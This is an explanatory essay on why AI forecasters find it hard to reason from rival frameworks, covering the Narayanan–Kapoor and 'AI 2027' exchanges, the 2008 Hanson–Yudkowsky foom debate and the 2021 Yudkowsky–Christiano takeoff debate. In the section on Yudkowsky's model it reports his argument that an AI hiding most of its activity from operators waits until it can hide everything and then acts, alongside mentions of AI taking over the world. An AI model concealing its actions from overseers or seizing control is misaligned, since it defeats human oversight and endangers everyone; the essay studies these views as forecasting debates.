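# Operating another person's model: why forecasters and researchers find it hard to reason from rival frameworks

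## What it means to operate another person's model

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) base their expectations on models, which are sets of assumptions about what drives AI development. Their models lead some forecasters to expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything within about a decade and to remake the world soon afterwards. Others expect a change on the scale of electricity or the internet, spread over several decades. The two camps have argued in public since at least 2008. People on both sides can repeat a rival's conclusion but keep finding that they can't operate the rival's model, which means using it to work out what the rival would say about a new question. This complaint, in short "I don't know how to operate your view", recurs throughout Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between two AI researchers.

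The reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, illustrates how people can know a forecast without understanding the model behind it. That April, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor had published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and expects its effects to arrive gradually. GPT-5 disappointed a lot of people, and interest in the essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) guessed that some readers had taken the disappointment as support for their view, which they found strange. They expect slow change because people and institutions take a long time to absorb a technology, even when its capabilities improve quickly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change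 anyone's mind about their view. Anyone who thought otherwise, supporter or rival, knew the forecast but had attached it to a different model, in which AI progress stalls.

### Four levels of understanding

There are four levels of understanding another person's forecast: repeating the conclusion, restating the argument in a way the forecaster accepts, working out what they would forecast on a new question, and knowing which evidence would surprise them. Narayanan's view is a good test case because he discussed it at length with Ajeya Cotra, who doubts it, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries that companies will at first apply AI mainly to AI research, so that the effects on everyone else arrive late and suddenly.

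Repeating Narayanan's conclusion that AI will change the world gradually, over decades, requires only memory. The GPT-5 episode shows that remembering the conclusion helps little when something new happens.

Restating Narayanan's argument is harder. In her attempt, Cotra said that systems such as travel-booking agents need trials in real conditions, where they fail and learn from failing, but developers have to wait for that data and customers don't much like being test subjects. So, she said, companies now build narrow products with a lot of hand-written code for unusual cases. Narayanan called this "mostly correct, with one clarification". AI systems can learn to handle the unusual cases, he said, but they will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks, and this imposes the speed limit. Without that clarification, a listener might expect the limit to vanish once AI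 systems no longer need the hand-written code, which Narayanan does not believe.

The person who holds a model judges whether a restatement of it is accurate. The ideological Turing test applies this standard more strictly by asking someone to pass for a believer in a view they reject. Steelmanning, or answering the strongest version of an argument, doesn't require the holder's agreement, since the holder may never have held that version. Even a careful opponent can fail to restate a model to its holder's satisfaction. Scott Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he broke Narayanan and Kapoor's essay into six theses, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that progress has strict "speed limits". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he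 had mostly talked past them, and that the points he treated as decisive were not decisive for them.

Deriving a forecast means applying the model to a case its holder has not yet addressed. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its own research. Someone who can operate Narayanan's model would accept the figures, suppose they rose to 100%, and then ask what is left for people to do. Someone who knows only his conclusion might guess instead that he would dispute the figures. He had told Cotra that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that once AI takes over some of the tasks, the job shifts to whatever AI still can't do. On this model, the remaining human work limits the pace, so even complete automation of the listed tasks produces no sudden jump. Narayanan argued almost exactly this in his published comment on the chart, saying that people keep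 the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise and still essential. He added a precedent from software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, ship moderately faster, and still need engineers.

Anyone using a cruder version of his model, in which AI is nothing to worry about, would also be surprised by the same comment. Narayanan singles out a closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, as the point where human control could fail, and he thinks it is a better target for regulation than most of the alternatives. Sometimes applying a model correctly yields no answer. On the Limitless Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the "AI 2027" authors, asked Narayanan for his own alternative story of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor think such detailed scenarios are meaningful only within the other side's way of thinking. A forecaster who filled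 in a "normal technology" scenario for 2035 on their behalf would be making up an answer they decline to give.

As for evidence that would surprise him, Narayanan accepted several candidates in the conversation with Cotra:

- strong transfer from games and simulations to open-ended tasks;
- an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, however slow and expensive it was;
- a general personal assistant, in 2025 or 2026, that worked out of the box;
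- an inside view of AI companies that showed them rapidly handing AI systems broad authority, including over significant sums of money.

The second item reflects his view that cost won't hold agents back for long, so an expensive agent would count nearly as much as a cheap one if people could rely on it. Cotra proposed all four tests herself, in one form or another, which is decent evidence that she knew where his model was vulnerable. It is weaker evidence that she could derive his forecasts, because she mostly asked for his answers without guessing them first. For instance, she asked how the expensive-agent experiment would turn out if somebody ran it that day, and he answered that more computing power alone would not make agents reliable enough.

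### Where two models differ

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The dates appear in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The three have a parameter disagreement, because they accept the same quantity as meaningful but differ on its value. In the same statement, Narayanan and Kapoor describe strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which nobody will develop in a laboratory because building it requires a feedback loop with the real world. Their disagreement with the other three is structural, about which quantities matter and how they are connected, so changing the dates would not turn one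 view into the other.

Structural disagreements tend to bring others with them. People who connect the quantities differently also come to use words differently, to accept different evidence and to find different questions worth asking. A model together with all of that is a framework, or worldview. (Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote about similar trouble between scientists.)

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems so that each gain helps to produce the next, produces both sorts of disagreement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Much depends on how far each gain contributes to the next. Yudkowsky compares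 the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce entirely different behaviour. After 10,000 rounds, the smaller factor shrinks a quantity to about one part in 22,000, while the larger makes it about 22,000 times bigger. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the real loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

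Someone who expects an explosion can argue with Naam about that number. Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to join that argument, because they hold that better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, however well the loop runs.

Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, meaning that if he changed his mind about it, he would also change his mind about the main question. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count it as a crux of theirs, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. The line between the two positions is therefore less clear than either side's summary suggests.

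Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expects poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which will greatly speed up programming well before anything more dramatic happens. This is gradualism, the view that AI's abilities and effects will grow along fairly smooth trends, with weaker systems having large effects first.

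Arguments about gradualism often depend on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first critical atomic pile, whose almost-working predecessors had almost no effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity and the internet. To someone using either class, the forecast it supports looks like the obvious default, and the other side seems to be asking for an exception.

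### Why forecasters compare models before the outcome

Rival weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day, but long-range forecasts of AI resolve over years or decades, and the early years may not show which model is better. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a workshop at which Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term but found none. In the resulting joint statement, both teams say that AI systems could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. Both also say that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Either result therefore wouldn't favor either team's model. When the host of the Limitless Podcast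 told Kokotajlo that Narayanan thought progress was slow, Kokotajlo agreed, and added that it had gone at about the speed he had predicted.

Meanwhile, governments and companies have to make decisions. To choose between the models before 2030, they must compare the reasoning behind them, which requires someone who can work out the consequences of both.

New data doesn't always help people understand a rival model. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts that some people in AI safety said the estimated acceleration made them feel physically ill, while sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had redacted some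 of the evidence and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. A reader who can operate only one model will understand one group's reaction and probably dismiss the other's as panic or complacency.

People can reject a rival's model without learning it, by checking its holders' predictions against what happened. Christiano did roughly this in 2021. He told Yudkowsky that, as far as he could extract any predictions for 2015–2020 from Yudkowsky's views, they had been much more wrong than right. In the same conversation, he said that he didn't understand the view very well. He held that anyone who wants credit afterwards has to make predictions in advance.

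Narayanan and Kapoor describe the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" as "eerily accurate". They say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a participant in a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo reviews his own forecasts and finds that he was too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about the leading companies' revenue.

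The investor's shortcut is reasonable, and for someone short of time it may be the best option. It works when the model's holders wrote down their predictions, but runs into trouble when they didn't. Yudkowsky thought that 2015–2020 had gone further in his direction than even he had expected. Christiano scored the same years and got the opposite result, because the two had never agreed on what Yudkowsky's view predicted for that period. Scoring an unwritten prediction requires first deriving it from the model, which is the skill the shortcut was supposed to make unnecessary. A record is also weak evidence about years unlike the ones it covers. If two models make the same predictions until 2029, a perfect score until then is no reason to prefer either.

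Anyone studying such a dispute can ask whether each side could state the other's view to the other's satisfaction, whether it could derive forecasts from that view on questions the holders had not already answered publicly, and whether anyone's forecast changed. A change in forecast is the easiest to observe but also the easiest to misread. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, all toward the slower view. The joint statement attributes these changes to events and to improvements in the forecasters' own timelines model.

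## Hanson and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, "foom" being their word for an AI very quickly improving itself. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI (one written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain) would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

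The two conclusions are easy to repeat, and Haggstrom (2013) summarizes them in two sentences. Hanson expects people to copy human brains into software and so transform the economy, while Yudkowsky gives more weight to an AI that improves itself until, within perhaps weeks or hours, it can take over the world. Their estimates of one probability differed tenfold. The two men derived their numbers from models with hardly a quantity in common, so despite appearances they were not disagreeing about the value of a shared parameter.

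### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson bases his model on economic history. *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), his account for a general audience, divides the human past into eras, or growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubles at roughly fixed intervals until it switches abruptly to a much faster mode.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
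|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

For foraging he had to use population as a stand-in for output: about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million humans over 2 million years.

If another switch comes and resembles the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson says the world economy would then double in a week to a month. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by his factors gives three weeks to three months, so his published figure is a bit short. He infers from the number of doublings per mode that a switch may already be overdue.

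Hanson next asks what could cause such a jump. A cheap substitute for human labour could, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Each sector is too small a part of the economy for an improvement in it alone to have that effect. His favoured candidate is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer. He expects many contributors because, in his account, most progress consists of small gains that builders and users find as they go. He thinks dozens of groups will try once a 1% chance at a working emulation costs less than a billion dollars, and that the leader will be at most about a year ahead.

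Hanson wrote that the economy might grow a million-fold within about five years of the first visible departure from trend, but he doubted that one project would leave all the others behind. People often remember him as expecting slow change. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes him as predicting "a gradual affair" like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions, spread over decades or centuries.

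The evidence for the modes is thin, as Hanson recognized. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) claims only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* criticizes this kind of curve-fitting more harshly, arguing that if a modeller writes output as some function of time plus an error, without specifying anything more about the error, every function fits. The commenter adds that the ancient data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may add little to verbal argument.

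### Yudkowsky's recursion

Yudkowsky starts from optimisation, by which he means hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. If someone shuffled the parts of a car at random, they would almost never get anything that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a lot of optimisation. He counts both natural selection and human thought as optimisation processes.

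He then distinguishes the process that optimises (the meta level) from what it produces (the object level). Evolution produced cats, but cats did not improve evolution. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain as the inventors of agriculture. He argues that a nearly constant optimiser has produced all of history, with a few exceptions such as sex, which changed how natural selection works. Progress has accelerated, in his view, only because one discovery opens the way to the next. If an AI could rewrite its own design, the optimiser would no longer stay nearly constant.

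Yudkowsky illustrates the difference that feedback makes with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at a constant speed *c* moves it a distance *x* = *ct*, which is a straight line on a graph. If its speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and the distance grows exponentially, as *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*). Yudkowsky thinks that when an optimiser's output feeds back into the optimiser, the curves that fit the history of optimisation will turn either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI clears a threshold. He thinks only a narrow range of values would give a smooth rise. He also expects the project that clears the threshold to keep the improvements, because they go into the AI's own mind.

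Yudkowsky's theory gives no doubling times. When the two men met in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking it against past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought of it as a source of quantitative predictions. He was willing to say that things should speed up, but not by how much.

### The same history, read twice

Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools in private until it can dominate most industries. He then gave a real case that came close. Douglas Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short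 because tools require thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as the few big ones Engelbart had. He asked why a small team of AI minds would do any better.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He focused on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's tools didn't change his engineers' brains, so on this reading his feedback loop was weak and his failure tells us very little about AI. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. To use Yudkowsky's reading, he needed a way to measure the strength of the loop, which economists had not supplied. Yudkowsky could not use Hanson's reading without first granting the point in dispute, that Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI belong in the same category.

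Hanson and Yudkowsky also explained the rise of humans differently. Hanson attributed our vast lead over chimpanzees to the difficulty of leaking innovations across the species boundary. Neighbours could copy farmers and industrialists, so those groups had far smaller leads, and he expected AI projects to leak too. Yudkowsky attributed the human lead to a new kind of optimiser that could design almost anything and pass on its results. Both accounts explain why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, but they lead people to ask different questions about AI: how easily companies can copy each other, on Hanson's account, or whether AI is a new kind of designer, on Yudkowsky's.

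Farming is the most instructive case, because here Hanson tried to operate Yudkowsky's model. He reasoned that if meta-level changes matter most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with natural selection and human culture. The next largest should coincide with cells and sex in biology, and with writing and science among humans. When he checked the fossil record, perhaps two of its five dramatic events were of the cells-and-sex kind, and none was of the kind that should have been largest. Humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar amounts, though the model seemed to imply that humans should have sped it up far more than the other two. Writing also couldn't have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

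Yudkowsky replied that he felt "a bit overinterpreted". He hadn't thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. Applying his model to it, he said that farming produced perhaps a hundred times as many people, each thinking slightly worse for lack of good food, and later a surplus that supported specialists, cities and writing. He also rejected Hanson's measure, because counting people, grain or animals can miss the quantity he cared about. If wolves that are 20% better at hunting but burn 10% more energy replace the older type, the sustainable number of wolves falls, even though evolution has produced a better hunter.

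The reply is fair, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory open to an objection. Hanson asked why, if past meta-level changes had no reliable connection with past accelerations, anyone should worry that a future one would cause an acceleration. Yudkowsky said that he used his theory only to answer easy questions, for which a rough fit to history was enough. By this stage Hanson had derived a forecast from Yudkowsky's model, and Yudkowsky had disowned the forecast without giving him a rule for deriving a better one.

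Hanson was no more successful at restating Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote it as a short proof: a machine can rewrite its code, so it can improve itself faster than a human brain can, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. He asked whether this was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky instead responded with the curves and the wheelbarrow. He added that Hanson seemed to think he knew what Yudkowsky would say next, but was wrong, and that he himself didn't feel he knew what Hanson would say next.

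Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, came closer to operating a rival's model than either Hanson or Yudkowsky. He accepted Hanson's emulations and asked what the first successful group would do with them. He argued that it could copy a few experts who shared an ideology and so obtain millions of skilled workers with the same aims, a cartel more united than any in history. Hanson answered that profit-seeking firms would choose people for skill rather than loyalty, and that even twins fight. They didn't settle how well copies of a person would cooperate, but they were at least disagreeing about the same question.

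### Abstractions and surface analogies

Each man also objected to the form of the other's reasoning. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on many cases over decades. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own abstractions, which few others had adopted and nobody had shown to work across a range of events.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson was extrapolating a surface pattern past the point where its causes would change. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, so he would expect it to speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them, however long it had held. He also objected that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" almost settled the argument by itself.

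Hanson argued that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on one's purpose. A hammer and a mask may share a texture and colour, which is essential to someone decorating a wall but irrelevant to someone packing a toolkit. He therefore asked which abstractions suit which purpose. Yudkowsky agreed that the choice of abstraction was the issue, but said that people choose abstractions by picturing causes, so Hanson must be relying on a causal picture of his own and should reveal it.

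A historical test might have helped here. Yudkowsky looked for a past case where a trend pointed one way and causal reasoning clearly pointed the other, but he admitted he found it hard to think of one.

Yudkowsky's idea of Hanson's view was not accurate either. In a passage in Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky says Hanson's "one true analogy" is to the farming and industrial revolutions, and that Hanson regards a crowded, competitive future of near-subsistence living as absolutely inevitable. Yet in 2008, when Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability between a quarter and a half.

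### Aumann's agreement theorem

Both men knew a theorem that seems to rule out this sort of stalemate. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior probabilities, update them correctly on different evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting probabilities for that event. This holds even if neither reveals any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

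In the proof, each person's evidence sorts the possible states of the world into groups whose members he can't tell apart. Let *M* be the smallest set that contains the true state and consists of whole groups for both people. If it is common knowledge that one person assigns event *A* the probability *p*, he must assign it *p* in each of his groups inside *M*, and averaging over those groups gives P(*A* | *M*) = *p*. The same reasoning for the other person, whose probability is *q*, gives P(*A* | *M*) = *q*, so *p* = *q*.

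Real people rarely satisfy the assumptions. They may not share a prior, and they don't update perfectly. The set-up also assumes that each person knows what the other would have concluded had he seen different evidence, which is close to being able to operate the other's model. Without that knowledge, it's hard to tell what evidence a rival's estimate of 10% is based on.

Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't even have common knowledge of each other's numbers, since Hanson was estimating Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky observed that they were looking at the question from such different angles that each found it more obvious that the other was plain wrong than that the other was rational. Someone who doubts a rival's rationality has no reason to move toward his estimate. The two also disagreed about how to proceed. Yudkowsky wanted to go through the background step by step and resolve each difference as it came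 up, while Hanson wanted the main argument first and at one point proposed that they pause until Yudkowsky felt ready to make it.

### After 2008

Hanson maintained in one of his last posts, "What Core Argument?", that he had still not found much of one. Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why".

They debated again in 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. It stated Yudkowsky's claim in Hanson's terms. The audience leaned slightly toward Yudkowsky beforehand and split almost evenly afterwards. Hanson did not consider this much of a victory, because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

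In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, and Yudkowsky wrote that progress in Go had confirmed his side of the debate. He later went further, saying that deep learning had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. Hanson wasn't persuaded, because he thought a leap at one board game was poor evidence that a single project could outgrow everyone else across the full range of economic tasks.

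One of Hanson's predictions was clear enough to score. He liked Cyc, a database of millions of commonsense facts that people had entered mostly by hand, and he expected AIs to be able to use it well before they could use ordinary human writing. Large language models learned from ordinary writing, so he was wrong. This favours Yudkowsky's belief that fairly simple general methods would beat a huge library of handmade parts. But several rival companies now train models of broadly similar ability, which is much closer to Hanson's picture of ideas leaking between projects and leads staying short, so a single axis can't show both results.

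Others have tried to score the debate more systematically. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers only the debate's collected text, to avoid cherry-picking, and uses each man as the baseline for the other. This helps in scoring what they wrote, but neither man's scenario included language models, so anyone who wants to count them has to decide what each man's model implied about them. Alexander thinks Hanson's position matters less than it did, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation. He says the main advocate of the gradualist side is now Paul Christiano, whose case doesn't depend on emulations.

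## Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed of takeoff, 2021

Christiano argued for gradualism in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". After the researcher Richard Ngo asked for his reaction, Yudkowsky spent more than four and a half hours on 14 September 2021 reading the essay and typing objections in a chat channel. Christiano joined that night, and the two argued on and off into the autumn, with eight other people taking part. Because they typed everything, the transcripts show where each man lost track of what the other meant.

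Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble understanding each other even before their discussion began. Christiano's essay describes a fast takeoff as one in which economic growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, but this description didn't match his view. He thought growth would stay near 5% until an AI killed everybody within seconds, so there would never be a year of 3,000% growth. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano claims that people could already build an AI able to learn anything given enough time, and that nobody bothers because it would be uselessly slow. Yudkowsky had no idea what this had to do with the speed of takeoff, and wrote, "I cannot pass the ITT of the author," meaning the ideological Turing test.

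### Christiano's model

Christiano thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If investors would pay some huge sum for an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier half that sum would have bought an AI that could transform the world, and its owners would have made enormous profits in the meantime. The effects should therefore show up in economic statistics well before anyone builds an AI that could take over.

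Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He put world growth in 2021 at 3% to 4% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. He expects growth to stay around 19% for some time before it reaches 100%.

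Humans look like a counterexample to steady progress, since chimpanzees have most of our brain design and almost none of our effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimps for being useful, and that a quality can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to climb steadily.

He then looks for the crossover point, where AI systems contribute as much to progress in AI as humans do. AI's contribution hardly matters at first, but it grows faster. Once it catches up, the pace depends mainly on how long AI takes to become twice as productive. Christiano guessed about a year, since he expected AI to be improving about as fast at the crossover as it was in 2021. From then on AI speeds up its own improvement, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

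These times add up to a finite total:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months.

The first doubling takes half of the two years, so AI's output is twice its starting level after 12 months, four times after 18 and eight times after 21. At each doubling, output is 24/(24 − *t*) times its starting level, where *t* is the number of months elapsed. That multiple grows without bound as *t* approaches 24, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then. Someone who knew only the name "slow takeoff" would badly misjudge what Christiano expects.

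The same schedule shows why the rival view struck Christiano as bizarre. On it, AI's doubling time falls to ten seconds only after 21 or 22 doublings, when its output is already millions of times what it was at the crossover. He asked why AI would overtake humans when its doubling time was ten seconds, if it could have done so when its doubling time was one year.

A week later he put the point another way, in terms of how long an AI system would need to foom without human help. He guessed that this time was halving every year. If so, an AI that needs two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needs two years, and the earlier AI would have finished fooming long before then.

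### Yudkowsky's model

Yudkowsky accepted that a less capable AI would come first, but denied that it must come much earlier or have much effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did, and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act. A small gain in ability can therefore bring a large change in behaviour.

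Christiano's essay argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple models of feedback don't behave so gradually, and his sharpest example was the nuclear reactor. In a reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. He compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by only 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations the second reaction is nearly 500 million times as large as the first. A steady rise in the factor would therefore produce almost no power at first and then an explosion.

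Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect AI to behave like this. The first was what he called a core of generality. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Evolution added few genes to produce this ability, so he inferred that some small additions to a mind make it capable in many subjects at once. He thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, lacked this core and that making it bigger wouldn't supply one.

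His other reason was that he thought regulation and bureaucracy blocked most of what a moderately clever AI could offer, so the economy would give no warning. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but companies then wait years for permission to sell it. AI could help to build houses, but in many places building them is illegal. Regulators shut down slightly better forms of digital money, so only something like Bitcoin, designed cleverly enough to get around the rules, survives. On this view, world output stays on trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore governments. He imagined that the company that ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, still a few years away from regulatory approval.

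Christiano thought this overestimated how much of the economy works like housing and medicine. Factories, robots, solar panels and data centres could all expand quickly, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to let them. But the reply helped him understand Yudkowsky's model, and by the end of the first night he said his main update was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable AI, though somebody might with a lethal one. He asked whether that was right. Yudkowsky more or less agreed, and added the core of generality and the multiplication factor as further reasons. This is the clearest case in the transcripts of one of them restating the other's view in terms the other accepted.

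### "Roughly as fast as the humans"

Most of the evening had gone worse. Early on, Christiano said that at some point an AI system would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether this prediction would come true if a narrow program helped lay out a computer chip, and the chip let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. He said he knew the answer was no, but he didn't know what narrower condition Christiano had in mind.

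Christiano said he meant that the whole field would move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked if that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. Yudkowsky replied that if human gatekeepers ever became the main bottleneck, the condition could never be met and no foom could occur. Christiano agreed that he would have been wrong in that case. He even thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused for years to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds.

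Yudkowsky's questions sound like heckling, and Christiano said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was failing to understand, not trying, or just being annoying. But they show that Christiano's crossover assumes human researchers and AI systems have speeds on a common scale, so that one can catch up with the other. Yudkowsky had no such scale. He pictured a series of strange prototypes, one of which ends the world. He had already told Christiano, "You think in a different language than I do," and he doubted that his own "native language" had a short sentence to translate Christiano's phrase "is roughly as fast as the humans".

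Christiano argued by analogy that human culture overtook biological evolution when it was changing things about as fast as evolution was. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory hominid intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Two weeks later Christiano gave something like an answer. His best guess was that early humans were smart enough to foom over a few hundred thousand years, roughly as long as evolution needed to improve their brains noticeably. He reasoned that if humans had been slower, a smarter successor species would have got there first.

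### Can anyone measure AI progress?

Christiano next tried to establish the scale directly by asking whether Yudkowsky agreed that one could measure how fast human researchers were improving their AI systems, for example by comparing 2021 with 2022. Yudkowsky said that one obviously could not, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a feeling that things had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say what had gone faster.

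Christiano proposed several measures of progress. One was the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. Others were the quality of the results, or the revenue, at a fixed level of spending. For a game such as Go, he suggested Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Yudkowsky thought the computing-power graph would be a "cool thing to measure" but saw no reason to think it tracked anything important.

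Christiano recognised that without a speed of AI progress, it is hard to say what automating that progress would mean, and his whole forecast is about automating it. He suspected that the difficulty was in combining many tasks into one measure that people care about. Yudkowsky worried instead that a measure can stay on trend while no longer representing what it was supposed to. For him the extreme case was world output, which he found it alien to care about at all, and he suspected that the talk of GDP obscured a crux of the disagreement.

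Yudkowsky later needed a measure of progress himself, when he was pressed for a prediction. He said that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing every human at it, as had already happened with Go compared with chess. Christiano was delighted and asked which tasks they should use. Yudkowsky said they would need something like Elo to compare a system with people, and that this was harder for programming, where Codex did only part of the job. He was therefore willing to measure AI against humans one task at a time, but he didn't believe in a general speed of progress from which anyone could tell how near the end was.

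### AlphaGo and Codex

Yudkowsky repeatedly complained that events surprise people who reason like Christiano. His main example was AlphaGo, a 2016 Go program. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo was, and on 21 September he tried to work out its size.

Before DeepMind entered the field, Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year, according to a graph published in advance. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was rated about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate, made in about five years, which put DeepMind eleven years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted a couple of years for extra hardware, and something for the way ratings drift upward when a program plays against itself. He ended at "probably 10" years ahead, and agreed that this was a lot bigger than his initial estimate of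 about five.

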